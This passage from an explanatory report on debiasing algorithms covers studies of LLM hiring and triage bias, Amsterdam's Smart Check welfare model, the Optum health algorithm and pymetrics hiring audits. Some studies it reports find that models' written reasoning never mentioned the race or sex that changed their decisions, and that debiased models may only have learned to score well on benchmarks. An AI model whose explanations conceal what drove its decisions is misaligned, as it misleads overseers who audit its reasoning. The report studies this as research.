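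These results also show when ignoring group membership is an error. If the text says that the grandfather could not open the app, a model has to use the word "grandfather" to identify the right person, which assumes nothing about old people in general. In medicine, a model that disregarded a patient's sex could overlook a pregnancy. Bai and colleagues also do not want to remove every stereotyped association from a model, since it might then be unable to recognise a stereotype. A useful test of debiasing therefore needs some cases where the group should make no difference, such as two identical résumés, and others where the correct answer depends on it.

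### Instructions in hiring tasks

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested two prompts on hiring decisions. They put different names or pronouns on 120 real résumés and gave them to seven models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The models rated each candidate, decided whether to hire them and proposed a salary. Overall, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, but most of the models offered them less pay. The largest pay gap, in one model's offers for consulting jobs, was 11 cents on the dollar. Averaged across industries, the gap was under 3 cents.

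Neither a request for reasons nor a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion reliably reduced the differences. The request for reasons also made the models hire 15% to 40% fewer people. The evidence against the two prompts is limited because the study scored bias by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. With thousands of answers, even a small difference has a p-value near zero, so a prompt could halve the difference and barely change the score.

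An instruction that reduces bias may not work for the reason its author supposes. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, proposed checking this by reversing the instruction and replacing it with nonsense. If a request to be polite works through its meaning, a request to be rude should make the output worse, and a string of random letters should have much less effect than the polite request. They found that debiasing methods sometimes fail these checks, though a simple instruction of their own passed.

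Asking a model to check itself has also had mixed results. In an example from *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word associations as soon as the user asked the title question. But GPT-4 largely failed to detect such bias when Bai and colleagues had it review its answers.

### Editing activations

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, report one of the stronger successes for debiasing. They first confirmed that anti-bias instructions work in simple tests, where a model sees a résumé and decides whether to interview the candidate. Given these instructions, four open models treated Black and white candidates almost equally.

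The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. The instructions stayed the same, but the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. An employer who tested the instructions only on a simple prompt would have missed these increases. When these models had to reason before deciding, the gap disappeared, but it came back when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

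The models' explanations did not reveal their bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the demographic signal changed, and none of its reasoning mentioned race or sex.

To remove the gap, Karvonen and Marks edited activations in the four open models:

1. They ran the model on short synthetic texts about people of different races and sexes, and averaged its activations for each group.
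2. They took the difference between two groups' averages as a direction, after rescaling the activations.
3. They found each group's average position along that direction and the midpoint between the two.
4. While the model processed a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint, at every layer and every word.

If the averages for the two groups are 2 and 6, activations at 3 and 7 both move to the midpoint, 4. This method is closely related to the linear erasure methods that Ravfogel, Belrose and others developed. Setting the position to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

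The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models. The share of candidates accepted in previously unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not simply make the models reject more people.

The edit's directions came from synthetic scenarios that signalled race and sex openly or through names, but it also reduced bias on real résumés where the only hint of race was membership of a college's alumni network. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) had removed only about half the bias and transferred poorly between prompts. Karvonen and Marks's results cover only two races and two sexes, and their hiring tasks mostly lacked job descriptions. Applying the edit requires access to a model's internals,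 which an employer renting a closed model lacks. The experiments also do not show whether the edit would survive further training, which reversed much of the benefit of erasure in the profession classifiers described earlier.

Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the opposite of what Bai and colleagues found when GPT-4 divided jobs between candidates. Removing the company's diversity language made little difference. The models also favoured graduates of historically Black colleges, so an indirect hint of race does not always trigger the negative stereotypes that dialect did. A developer who assumed that bias always disadvantages the same group could widen such a gap.

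### Teaching a model a procedure

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people. These include imagining someone who contradicts a stereotype and taking the perspective of someone the stereotype describes. They turned each technique into a three-step procedure. A model can learn the procedure from an example in the prompt or from further training, or follow it as instructions for revising its first answer.

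Raj and colleagues tested these approaches on three models and compared them with 11 existing methods on five bias benchmarks. Revision with training and revision without it had the two best average ranks on every model. Training alone helped much less. Some existing methods had similarly low bias scores but did far worse on reasoning tests. The best versions of the new method preserved reasoning accuracy, which in one case was around 90% with an average bias of 2%.

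A model trained only on gender examples also became less biased about other attributes. The largest reduction was 14.8% relative to the original model (the paper also gives this figure as percentage points), and most of the original bias remained.

The method avoids one weakness of simpler prompts, general evasiveness, because a generally evasive model would have failed the reasoning tests. But those tests cover science and everyday cause and effect, so a model could pass them and still dodge questions that mention a social group. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the models only learned to give answers that score well on benchmarks.

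### Does a preference survive rewording?

If a bias disappears when someone rephrases the question, a test with a single wording may give a misleading result. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, built a test around this problem. They put each question to a model 30 times in the same words, then in 30 everyday scenarios. The score is

depth = (share of direct answers that give the favourite) × (share of scenarios in which it returns)

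Vo and colleagues calculate the depth of a preference by multiplying how often a model gives its favourite answer when asked directly by how often it does so in scenarios. One model always named the monarch when asked directly for a random popular butterfly, and chose it in 93% of scenarios, such as picking a picture for a birthday invitation, for a depth of 1.00 × 0.93 = 0.93. Asked for a random number, it chose 42 in 73% of direct answers but only 13% of scenarios, for a depth of about 0.10. They call a preference deep if its depth is above 0.40 and the model gives the favourite in over 65% of direct answers, and shallow if only the second condition holds.

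The test covered 4,442 questions and four models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On average, 52.8% of the questions produced a strong preference, but only a quarter of these preferences were deep. In Olmo 3, a model whose training stages are all public, most of the deep preferences were present before any training on sample answers.

| Olmo 3 | Deep | Shallow |
|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 10.8% | 25.0% |
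| After a new system prompt | 9.2% | 19.2% |
| After further training | 6.3% | 14.7% |

Vo and colleagues conclude that deep preferences are harder to remove than shallow ones because they fell by fewer percentage points. But further training removed about the same proportion of each, 42% of the deep preferences and 41% of the shallow ones. The prompt removed 15% of the deep ones and 23% of the shallow ones, so the conclusion holds better for prompts. The questions are mostly about things like butterflies, films and numbers, so the percentages don't measure bias between social groups. The same design could measure such bias, for instance by describing one hiring decision in 30 ways.

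Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied how the wording of questions about social groups affects bias. On ambiguous BBQ questions, eight models were on average twice as biased when the wording was negative as when it was positive. Averaging over both wordings can hide this difference. One Llama model scored 28.1 on negatively worded questions about disability and −13.3 on positively worded ones, which gives an average of about 7. A score below zero means that answers went against the stereotype.

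Existing prompts often lowered average bias without reducing the difference in bias between wordings. Lim and colleagues prompted models to consider the opposite wording, write a fairness guideline and revise their first answer. This reduced both average bias and the difference between wordings by more than 90%. This result alone does not rule out evasiveness, because "unknown" is always the right answer to an ambiguous question.

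### Teams of models

Some medical systems have several copies of a model discuss a case before making a decision, in the hope that the group will correct individual errors. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, found that discussion did not remove a bias that the members shared. They made versions of 120 real emergency cases that differed only in the patient's race. Teams of five assigned each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The experiment covered five model families and four team structures, which determined whose answers each member could see.

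In all 20 combinations, the Black version of a patient received more urgent care on average than the white version. The gaps were small, equivalent to changing the urgency by one level for somewhere between one in 50 and one in 15 patients, and they are convincing only because they were all in the same direction. The team's answers had a smaller gap than its members' first answers in seven combinations, and an equal or larger gap in the other 13. Accuracy was nearly the same for both races, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

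Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level. By then, race had already influenced the members' ordinary-looking urgency ratings. Asking each member to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues also collected 1,983 written explanations from cases where the decision depended on race, and none mentioned race.

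One proposed remedy gives each model in a team a description of the same patient with a different stated race. When every model received all the others' answers, the gap between the answers of models given a Black patient and those given a white one shrank by 67% to 94%. When each model received only the previous model's answer, the gap persisted in two model families and widened in three. These figures measure disagreement within the team. Either way, the final decision could not depend on the stated race, because the last step used a description that omitted it.

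A simpler correction also worked. Giving every member a description that omitted race removed the gap by design and barely changed accuracy. Deleting the attribute can therefore succeed if it is done before any model reads the case, at least when race appears as a single label. Real records also contain proxies for race. Wang and colleagues suggest their more elaborate method for such records but did not test it on them.

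## Corrected algorithms in welfare and health care

Tests on stored data cannot show how a corrected model will behave on real cases. In 2023, Amsterdam ran a debiased model on welfare applicants, and the disparities returned in the opposite direction. In the United States, researchers and the maker of a widely used health algorithm greatly reduced a racial disparity by changing what the algorithm predicted.

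### How Smart Check selected applications

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to pass the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. In 2019 the city began work on Smart Check, a model that was meant to take over this first screening, send fewer people to investigators and catch more applications with errors. Officials also wanted to avoid another scandal like the one over childcare benefits, in which the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

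The city gave the model to journalists and ran tests for them on its own records. The journalists described their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The Pulitzer Center published a longer account, written with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

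Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. None was a protected attribute, and the designers also tried to leave out proxies such as postcodes.

### A verdict that depends on the criterion

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model:

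| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model appears unfair to non-Dutch applicants judging by the first three rows, but unfair to Dutch applicants judging by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

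All four rows describe the same decisions. The model flagged 530 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly, and 346 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation. Because these base rates differ so much, the criteria conflict, as they did for COMPAS.

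The city decided to equalise the second row, the share of each whole group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the fourth row as too concerned with the model's efficiency. But the second row understates the difference for people who had done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged as a share of all applicants in their group, but 1.7 times as likely as a share of blameless applicants, which is the measure in the third row. Even if the city had achieved its goal exactly, with 15% of each whole group wrongly flagged, the model would still have flagged 37% of blameless non-Dutch applicants and 28% of blameless Dutch ones.

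The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for the same kind of error, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers showed the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

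### Reweighing and the pilot

To correct the model, the city used reweighing. Past cases that merited investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. Cases that did not merit investigation were weighted the opposite way. The city did not try to correct gaps by sex, age or parenthood.

As the city wanted, reweighing made the share of people wrongly flagged in the test data almost the same for Western and non-Western nationalities, and for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes this claim,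 although it now lists the model as out of use.

Some people were worse off even on the test data. The gap in how often flags were wrong grew substantially. The original model had wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and reweighing widened that difference too. Contrary to Lighthouse Reports' claim, such trade-offs can be avoided in some cases, because a model that predicts better can narrow several gaps at once. But reweighing gave Smart Check no new information about applicants.

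In 2023 the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to between June and August, while the Algorithm Register puts it between April and July. The gaps reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also failed at its other task, because it sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023.

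### Why the gaps may have reversed

Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applications in their ordinary work. A model trained on such data gives ordinary applicants scores that are too high. Suppose half the training cases merit investigation and a score of 0.56 correctly means a 56% chance among those cases. If only 7% of real applicants merit investigation, the same evidence about a person implies a chance of about 9%. The city's cutoff of 0.56 was therefore likely to flag far too many people.

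Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could easily have raised the cutoff, but that the reversal is harder to explain. A lower base rate would make everyone's scores too high, but that alone would not shift the disadvantage from one group to the other.

The reweighing may have overcorrected, which could explain the reversal by nationality. It is unlikely to explain the reversal by sex, because the city had not corrected for sex and the reweighed model still wrongly flagged men more often on the test data. Something else must have differed between the test and the pilot. For instance, the applications came from different years, and the people who applied may have changed.

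The labels are another weak point, because the city admitted that its staff interpreted "worth investigating" subjectively. If the people who checked the pilot's flags applied a different standard from those who checked earlier flags, the measured gaps could change even if the model treated everyone as before. The pilot's errors did fall on the same groups as the caseworkers' errors, but two such matches are weak evidence of a common cause.

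The training cases also included only people whom staff had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and a model trained on the results could learn to treat applicants with similar features as low-risk. A human bias against one group could therefore have produced a model biased against the other. This is conjecture, but it fits the first test, in which the model was harder on non-Dutch applicants although the caseworkers had been harder on Dutch ones.

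Chance may also have played a part. Lighthouse Reports gives no test of statistical significance, and 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose half came from men and half from women. If the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a difference at least that large would arise about one time in six even if men and women were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. If it wrongly flagged 20% and 24.4%, the chance would be about one in 30. The journalists also divided the applicants in eight ways, by sex, nationality, age and parenthood, which made at least one sizeable gap more likely to appear by chance.

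Lighthouse Reports acknowledges further limits to the analysis. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists had to trust the totals it calculated for them. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not reproduce its own split of the data into training and test sets. Its new figures for the reweighed model also differed from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the overall results were similar.

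The pilot is therefore good evidence that success on test data did not carry over into use, but much weaker evidence that reweighing caused the new gaps or that the gaps would have lasted.

### What officials and recipients concluded

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model, though he accepted that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink thought he could not have justified continuing with a biased algorithm. Bodaar, the policy adviser on the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

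Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had helped build Smart Check, was uneasy about the decision for another reason. The city went back to a manual process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Nobody had tried to correct the caseworkers' bias systematically, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. To judge the model fairly, the city would need to compare it with these caseworkers on the same applications. Accounts differ on whether the pilot allowed this. In the Pulitzer Center version, a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening and left the city with nothing to compare.

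The Participation Council, a committee of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, had opposed the project long before the pilot. Its objections led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the existing process also discriminated, and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the burden of paperwork and its distrust of recipients, and no bias test result would have resolved these concerns or the council's objections to the experiment.

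Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, also warned that reweighing by nationality might help migrants on average but leave the model unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. The published results report sex and nationality separately, so they do not show whether he was right.

Surveys suggest that officials should not assume they know how recipients feel about such systems. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) describes asking more than 3,200 people in the US and UK to choose between slower decisions by a person and faster decisions by AI with more wrongful rejections. Welfare recipients were more averse to AI than other people, who overestimated how much recipients would trust it even when paid for accurate guesses. The option of appealing to a human raised trust only slightly.

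The City of Amsterdam has since said in an internal document that it wants to treat a welfare application as a request for help, after years in which it often focused on checking whether applications were lawful.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

US health systems use algorithms to choose which patients with complex illnesses get extra support, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. PBS, in *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*, identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum sells. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

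The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose risk scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider everyone else in the top 45%. At the cutoff for the top 3%, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings than white patients with the same score.

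The algorithm did not use race. The problem was its label, the quantity it learned to predict. The programme was for people with great health needs, but the algorithm predicted the cost of their care. Black patients generated on average $1,801 less in costs per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several likely reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore rank a Black patient below an equally sick white one.

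The algorithm was well calibrated on cost but badly calibrated on health, so an audit that used costs would have missed the problem. Among patients with a median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and the figures were similarly close for high scores. Equalising the errors in its cost predictions would still have left the algorithm predicting the wrong outcome, cost rather than health.

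Obermeyer and colleagues simulated the effect on patients by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff for automatic selection with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors made little difference to the share of Black patients among those who enrolled. That share was 19.2%, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

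### Changing the predicted quantity

To test the remedy, the researchers trained three new models in the same way, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. "Avoidable cost" means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Quantity predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
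|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected and identified more of the illness. The correction made selection more accurate for a programme meant to help the sick, so it did not work by levelling down. White patients lost places because the total was fixed, but those places went to people in worse health.

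The last model captured about a quarter less of the total cost than the first, which matters to a buyer who mainly wants to save money. GovTech reported that under the contracts in the study, doctors and hospitals bore some of the financial risk for the cost of care. Predicting cost was also standard in the industry. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries compared the accuracy of the 10 most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

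The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 patients. Black patients had, in total, 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. The two teams then kept the algorithm's data, features and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

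The measure of success was closely related to the new target, so some improvement was almost certain. A model that partly predicts health should leave smaller differences in health between people with the same score. This is less of a problem than it was for the word embeddings that were corrected and judged by the same projections, because the programme is supposed to address patients' illness. A stricter test would use outcomes outside the index, such as blood pressure, or check whether the patients selected by the new version benefited more.

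Counts of chronic conditions can also be unfair, because records miss illnesses in patients who have trouble reaching a doctor. If records miss more illnesses in Black patients, the original disparity was larger than the counts show, and a model trained on recorded illness will reproduce part of it.

### What became of the correction

In response to the study, New York's insurance regulators told UnitedHealth Group, Optum's parent company, to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings. When the study came out, the company said the researchers had confirmed that its model was highly predictive of cost, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. This was true, but the researchers had objected to using cost as a stand-in for need.

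PBS reported that Optum was working with the researchers on a solution, and the study mentions a goal of adding improvements to a future version. In December 2019 Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the study's authors, wrote in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, in The New York Times, that his team and the manufacturer had each built a prototype that would remove the bias. He added that the researchers had offered to help health systems build new algorithms for free, and that many had accepted.

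There appears to be no published evidence that Optum sold the corrected version, that hospitals used it, or that the disparity stayed small if they did. The matter was still open in June 2026, when Obermeyer discussed the industry's progress in an interview that KFF, a health policy organisation, titled *Is AI (Still) Biased?*.

Outside pressure to correct biased algorithms may be weakening. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI*, writes that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the means to detect unfairness, while the US government is narrowing its requirements. Runquist therefore addresses the executives who buy these tools, and proposes that they audit products for equity before purchase, include transparency requirements in contracts and keep measuring disparities afterwards. Most of the evidence concerns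 bias against Black patients, so less is known about how these tools treat other groups.

### Correcting weights and correcting the target

Amsterdam changed how much each past case counted but kept a label that its own staff interpreted subjectively, while the health researchers kept the training procedure and replaced the label. There is some reason to expect a label change to last longer. The weights in reweighing depend on how often each group and label occur together in one set of records, and Amsterdam's records did not resemble its applicants. A better label changes what the model predicts for every patient, so the correction does not rely on one mix of groups and outcomes. Changing the label also helped in both the hospital's data and the manufacturer's national data.

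The two cases cannot confirm this, because their evidence comes from different stages. The 84% reduction was measured on test data, and Amsterdam's reweighed model also looked like a success at that stage. The projects also differed in their data and in what selection meant. The manufacturer had records of 3.7 million patients, while the city had 3,400 past investigations and a badly chosen cutoff. Patients who were selected got extra care, while people selected in Amsterdam faced an intrusive investigation.

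A better label was also harder to find for Amsterdam than for the hospital. The hospital already had diagnoses and test results for patients whether or not they entered the programme, but the city had findings only for people it had investigated. It could have investigated a random sample of applicants, under a stricter definition of error, to learn how errors were actually distributed. That would have meant demanding bank statements from many people whom nobody had reason to suspect, and perhaps visiting their homes.

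## Debiased systems in hiring and advertising

Amsterdam gave up its corrected model after a small pilot. Companies that screen job applicants or deliver advertisements have used corrected systems on millions of people, and outside researchers have studied two of them closely.

### How pymetrics tested its models

The company pymetrics screened job applicants for large employers using short online games, which it designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job it trained a model to recommend applicants who played like the employer's successful staff. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, described how the company debiased these models before release:

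1. Typically 50 to 100 high-performing employees played the games, and pymetrics drew a comparison group from its database of past players.
2. A data scientist searched for the set of game features that best separated the two groups while producing the smallest gaps by race and sex.
3. The data scientist checked for those gaps on a third group, usually more than 10,000 past players who had reported their race and sex. It contained equal proportions of each legally protected group.
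4. The company released a model only if it met the four-fifths rule.

The four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, flags a selection procedure when one group's selection rate is under 80% of the most selected group's rate. If a model passed 60% of white players, for example, it had to pass at least 48% of Black players. The company applied the rule at two cutoffs, one that passed the top half of players and one that passed the top 30%. If no model qualified, the company released none.

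This method does not adjust scores by group, and the finished model never receives an applicant's race or sex. In 2020, Wilson and colleagues inspected the code and tried, without success, to get a biased model through the tests by supplying manipulated employee data. The company paid for the audit and four of its staff co-wrote the paper, but the auditors were paid before delivering their results and kept the right to publish them.

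The auditors could not fully check whether the test group resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. A model that treats past players equally may still treat applicants for one bank's analyst jobs unequally. The company said it kept testing models after release and replaced any that failed, but Wilson and colleagues did not audit this testing.

### Gaps that pooling hides

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of almost 4.2 million applications, which about 3.4 million people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, above the 80% minimum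 set by the four-fifths rule.

But US guidelines apply the rule to each job, so the researchers repeated the analysis position by position. They counted a position as having adverse impact on a group if the group's rate was under 80% of the highest rate and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Of the 772 positions they could test for adverse impact on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) had it. Those 82 positions received 25.9% of the applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications.

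An imaginary vendor with two jobs shows how pooling can hide such gaps:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Job 2 | 35 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 105 of 200 | 105 of 200 | 1.00 |

The results for each job fall far short of the rule, but the vendor's combined results appear to meet it perfectly. A Black applicant for the first job does not benefit from Black applicants' advantage in the second.

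Large opposite gaps of this kind were rare in the pymetrics data, where only 4 of 877 positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Pooling mostly hid the disparities by mixing large gaps with small ones. Suppose a vendor's system recommends 70 of 100 white applicants and 50 of 100 Black applicants for one job, a ratio of 0.71, and 60 of 100 applicants in each group for a second job. The pooled ratio is 110 ÷ 130, or 0.85, so the vendor passes even though the first job fails.

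If Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 of their 39,986 applications would have been recommended. The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race and many positions had too few who did.

Testing each position separately still misses people whom the models reject everywhere, so a vendor could satisfy the four-fifths rule for every position while repeatedly rejecting the same people. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so all their applications in that period used the same results. Among people who applied to four positions, about 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Some of the people rejected for all four jobs may have been poor candidates for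 each, but Bommasani and colleagues had no separate measure of ability to check this.

### Whether the debiasing failed

Bommasani and colleagues note that these gaps arose even though pymetrics aimed to debias every model. They could not see how the company had developed the models or whether a less discriminatory alternative was available at similar cost, and they don't claim that the debiasing did not work.

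The records have several possible explanations. The applicants for some jobs may have differed from the test group. Such differences can undo a correction, as they did when researchers moved corrected income models between US states. The company may also have found and replaced some of the worst models, in which case the records would still include the people those models had rejected.

The records also do not show what would have happened without debiasing. Suppose a released model has a ratio of 0.70 between Black and white applicants. If the uncorrected model would have had a ratio of 0.50 on the same applicants, the correction narrowed the gap, but not by enough; if the ratio would have been 0.90, the correction did harm. Someone who sees only the released model's decisions cannot tell which of these happened.

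The company could easily have supplied the missing comparison. Its models always give the same score to the same game results, and it stored those results. For another part of the study, pymetrics scored 939 applicants with 495 different models, including models for jobs they had never applied for. It could also have scored real applicants with a model trained without the fairness search. Researchers who test language models on résumés make a similar comparison when they change only a name and run the model again. They cannot rerun a human recruiter's decision as cleanly, which is why the study of age discrimination described earlier used fictitious applicants.

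### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and the city's worked example seems to pool all of it. An auditor who followed that example with the pymetrics records would have found ratios above 0.8 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white applicants and missed the 82 positions.

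Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to measure each position separately. This would fix the problem for large employers, but results for positions with few applicants are often unreliable. In the pymetrics data, 974 of the 1,746 positions could not be tested for adverse impact on Black applicants. Auditors could examine these positions in groups of similar jobs, but grouping can also hide gaps. When the researchers combined positions by occupation, the pooled ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering.

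It is hard to tell from published audits how common such gaps are. A 2024 study by Wright and colleagues, cited in *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), found that only 5% of 391 employers had posted an audit. Of those audits, 96% reported ratios above 0.8. Employers have some discretion to decide whether the law covers them, so a missing audit does not prove a violation. Those with poor results may also have chosen not to publish, which would make the 96% unrepresentative.

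### Equal totals at a public employment agency

Galdón-Clavell's own audit found a similar pattern in Spain. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, matches job seekers with vacancies. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and then draw up a shortlist for the employer. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

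Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be due to chance. The figures imply that women's hiring rate was about 93% of men's, so a test of final outcomes would have raised no alarm. Earlier in the process, at the shortlisting stage, women did worse in full-time jobs and in those that paid more:

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
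|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The gap also varied with age. Staff shortlisted 10.4% of women aged 46 to 55, compared with 13.3% of men that age, while the youngest men and women had similar rates. In 15 of 20 sectors, women's profiles were matched to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men's were.

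Some exclusions would not appear in any comparison of selection rates. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but the records contained none of them. They may never have registered, the agency's searches may have left them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine what caused the gaps. The records contained no qualifications or work experience, and nobody had logged staff's search terms. Staff could filter candidates by sex and age, but no record shows whether they did. TalentClue's maker did not disclose how the platform ranked people, even to the agency.

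The gap in shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, although the audit documents no deliberate correction. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%. If the rates for men and women had both halved, the gap would have been about 3.3 points, so women's relative position seems to have improved. If the agency had introduced a debiasing method in 2018, it could easily have credited the method with this improvement. An evaluator who compares a system before and after a correction therefore also needs to track a similar uncorrected system over the same period.

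### Meta's correction for housing advertisements

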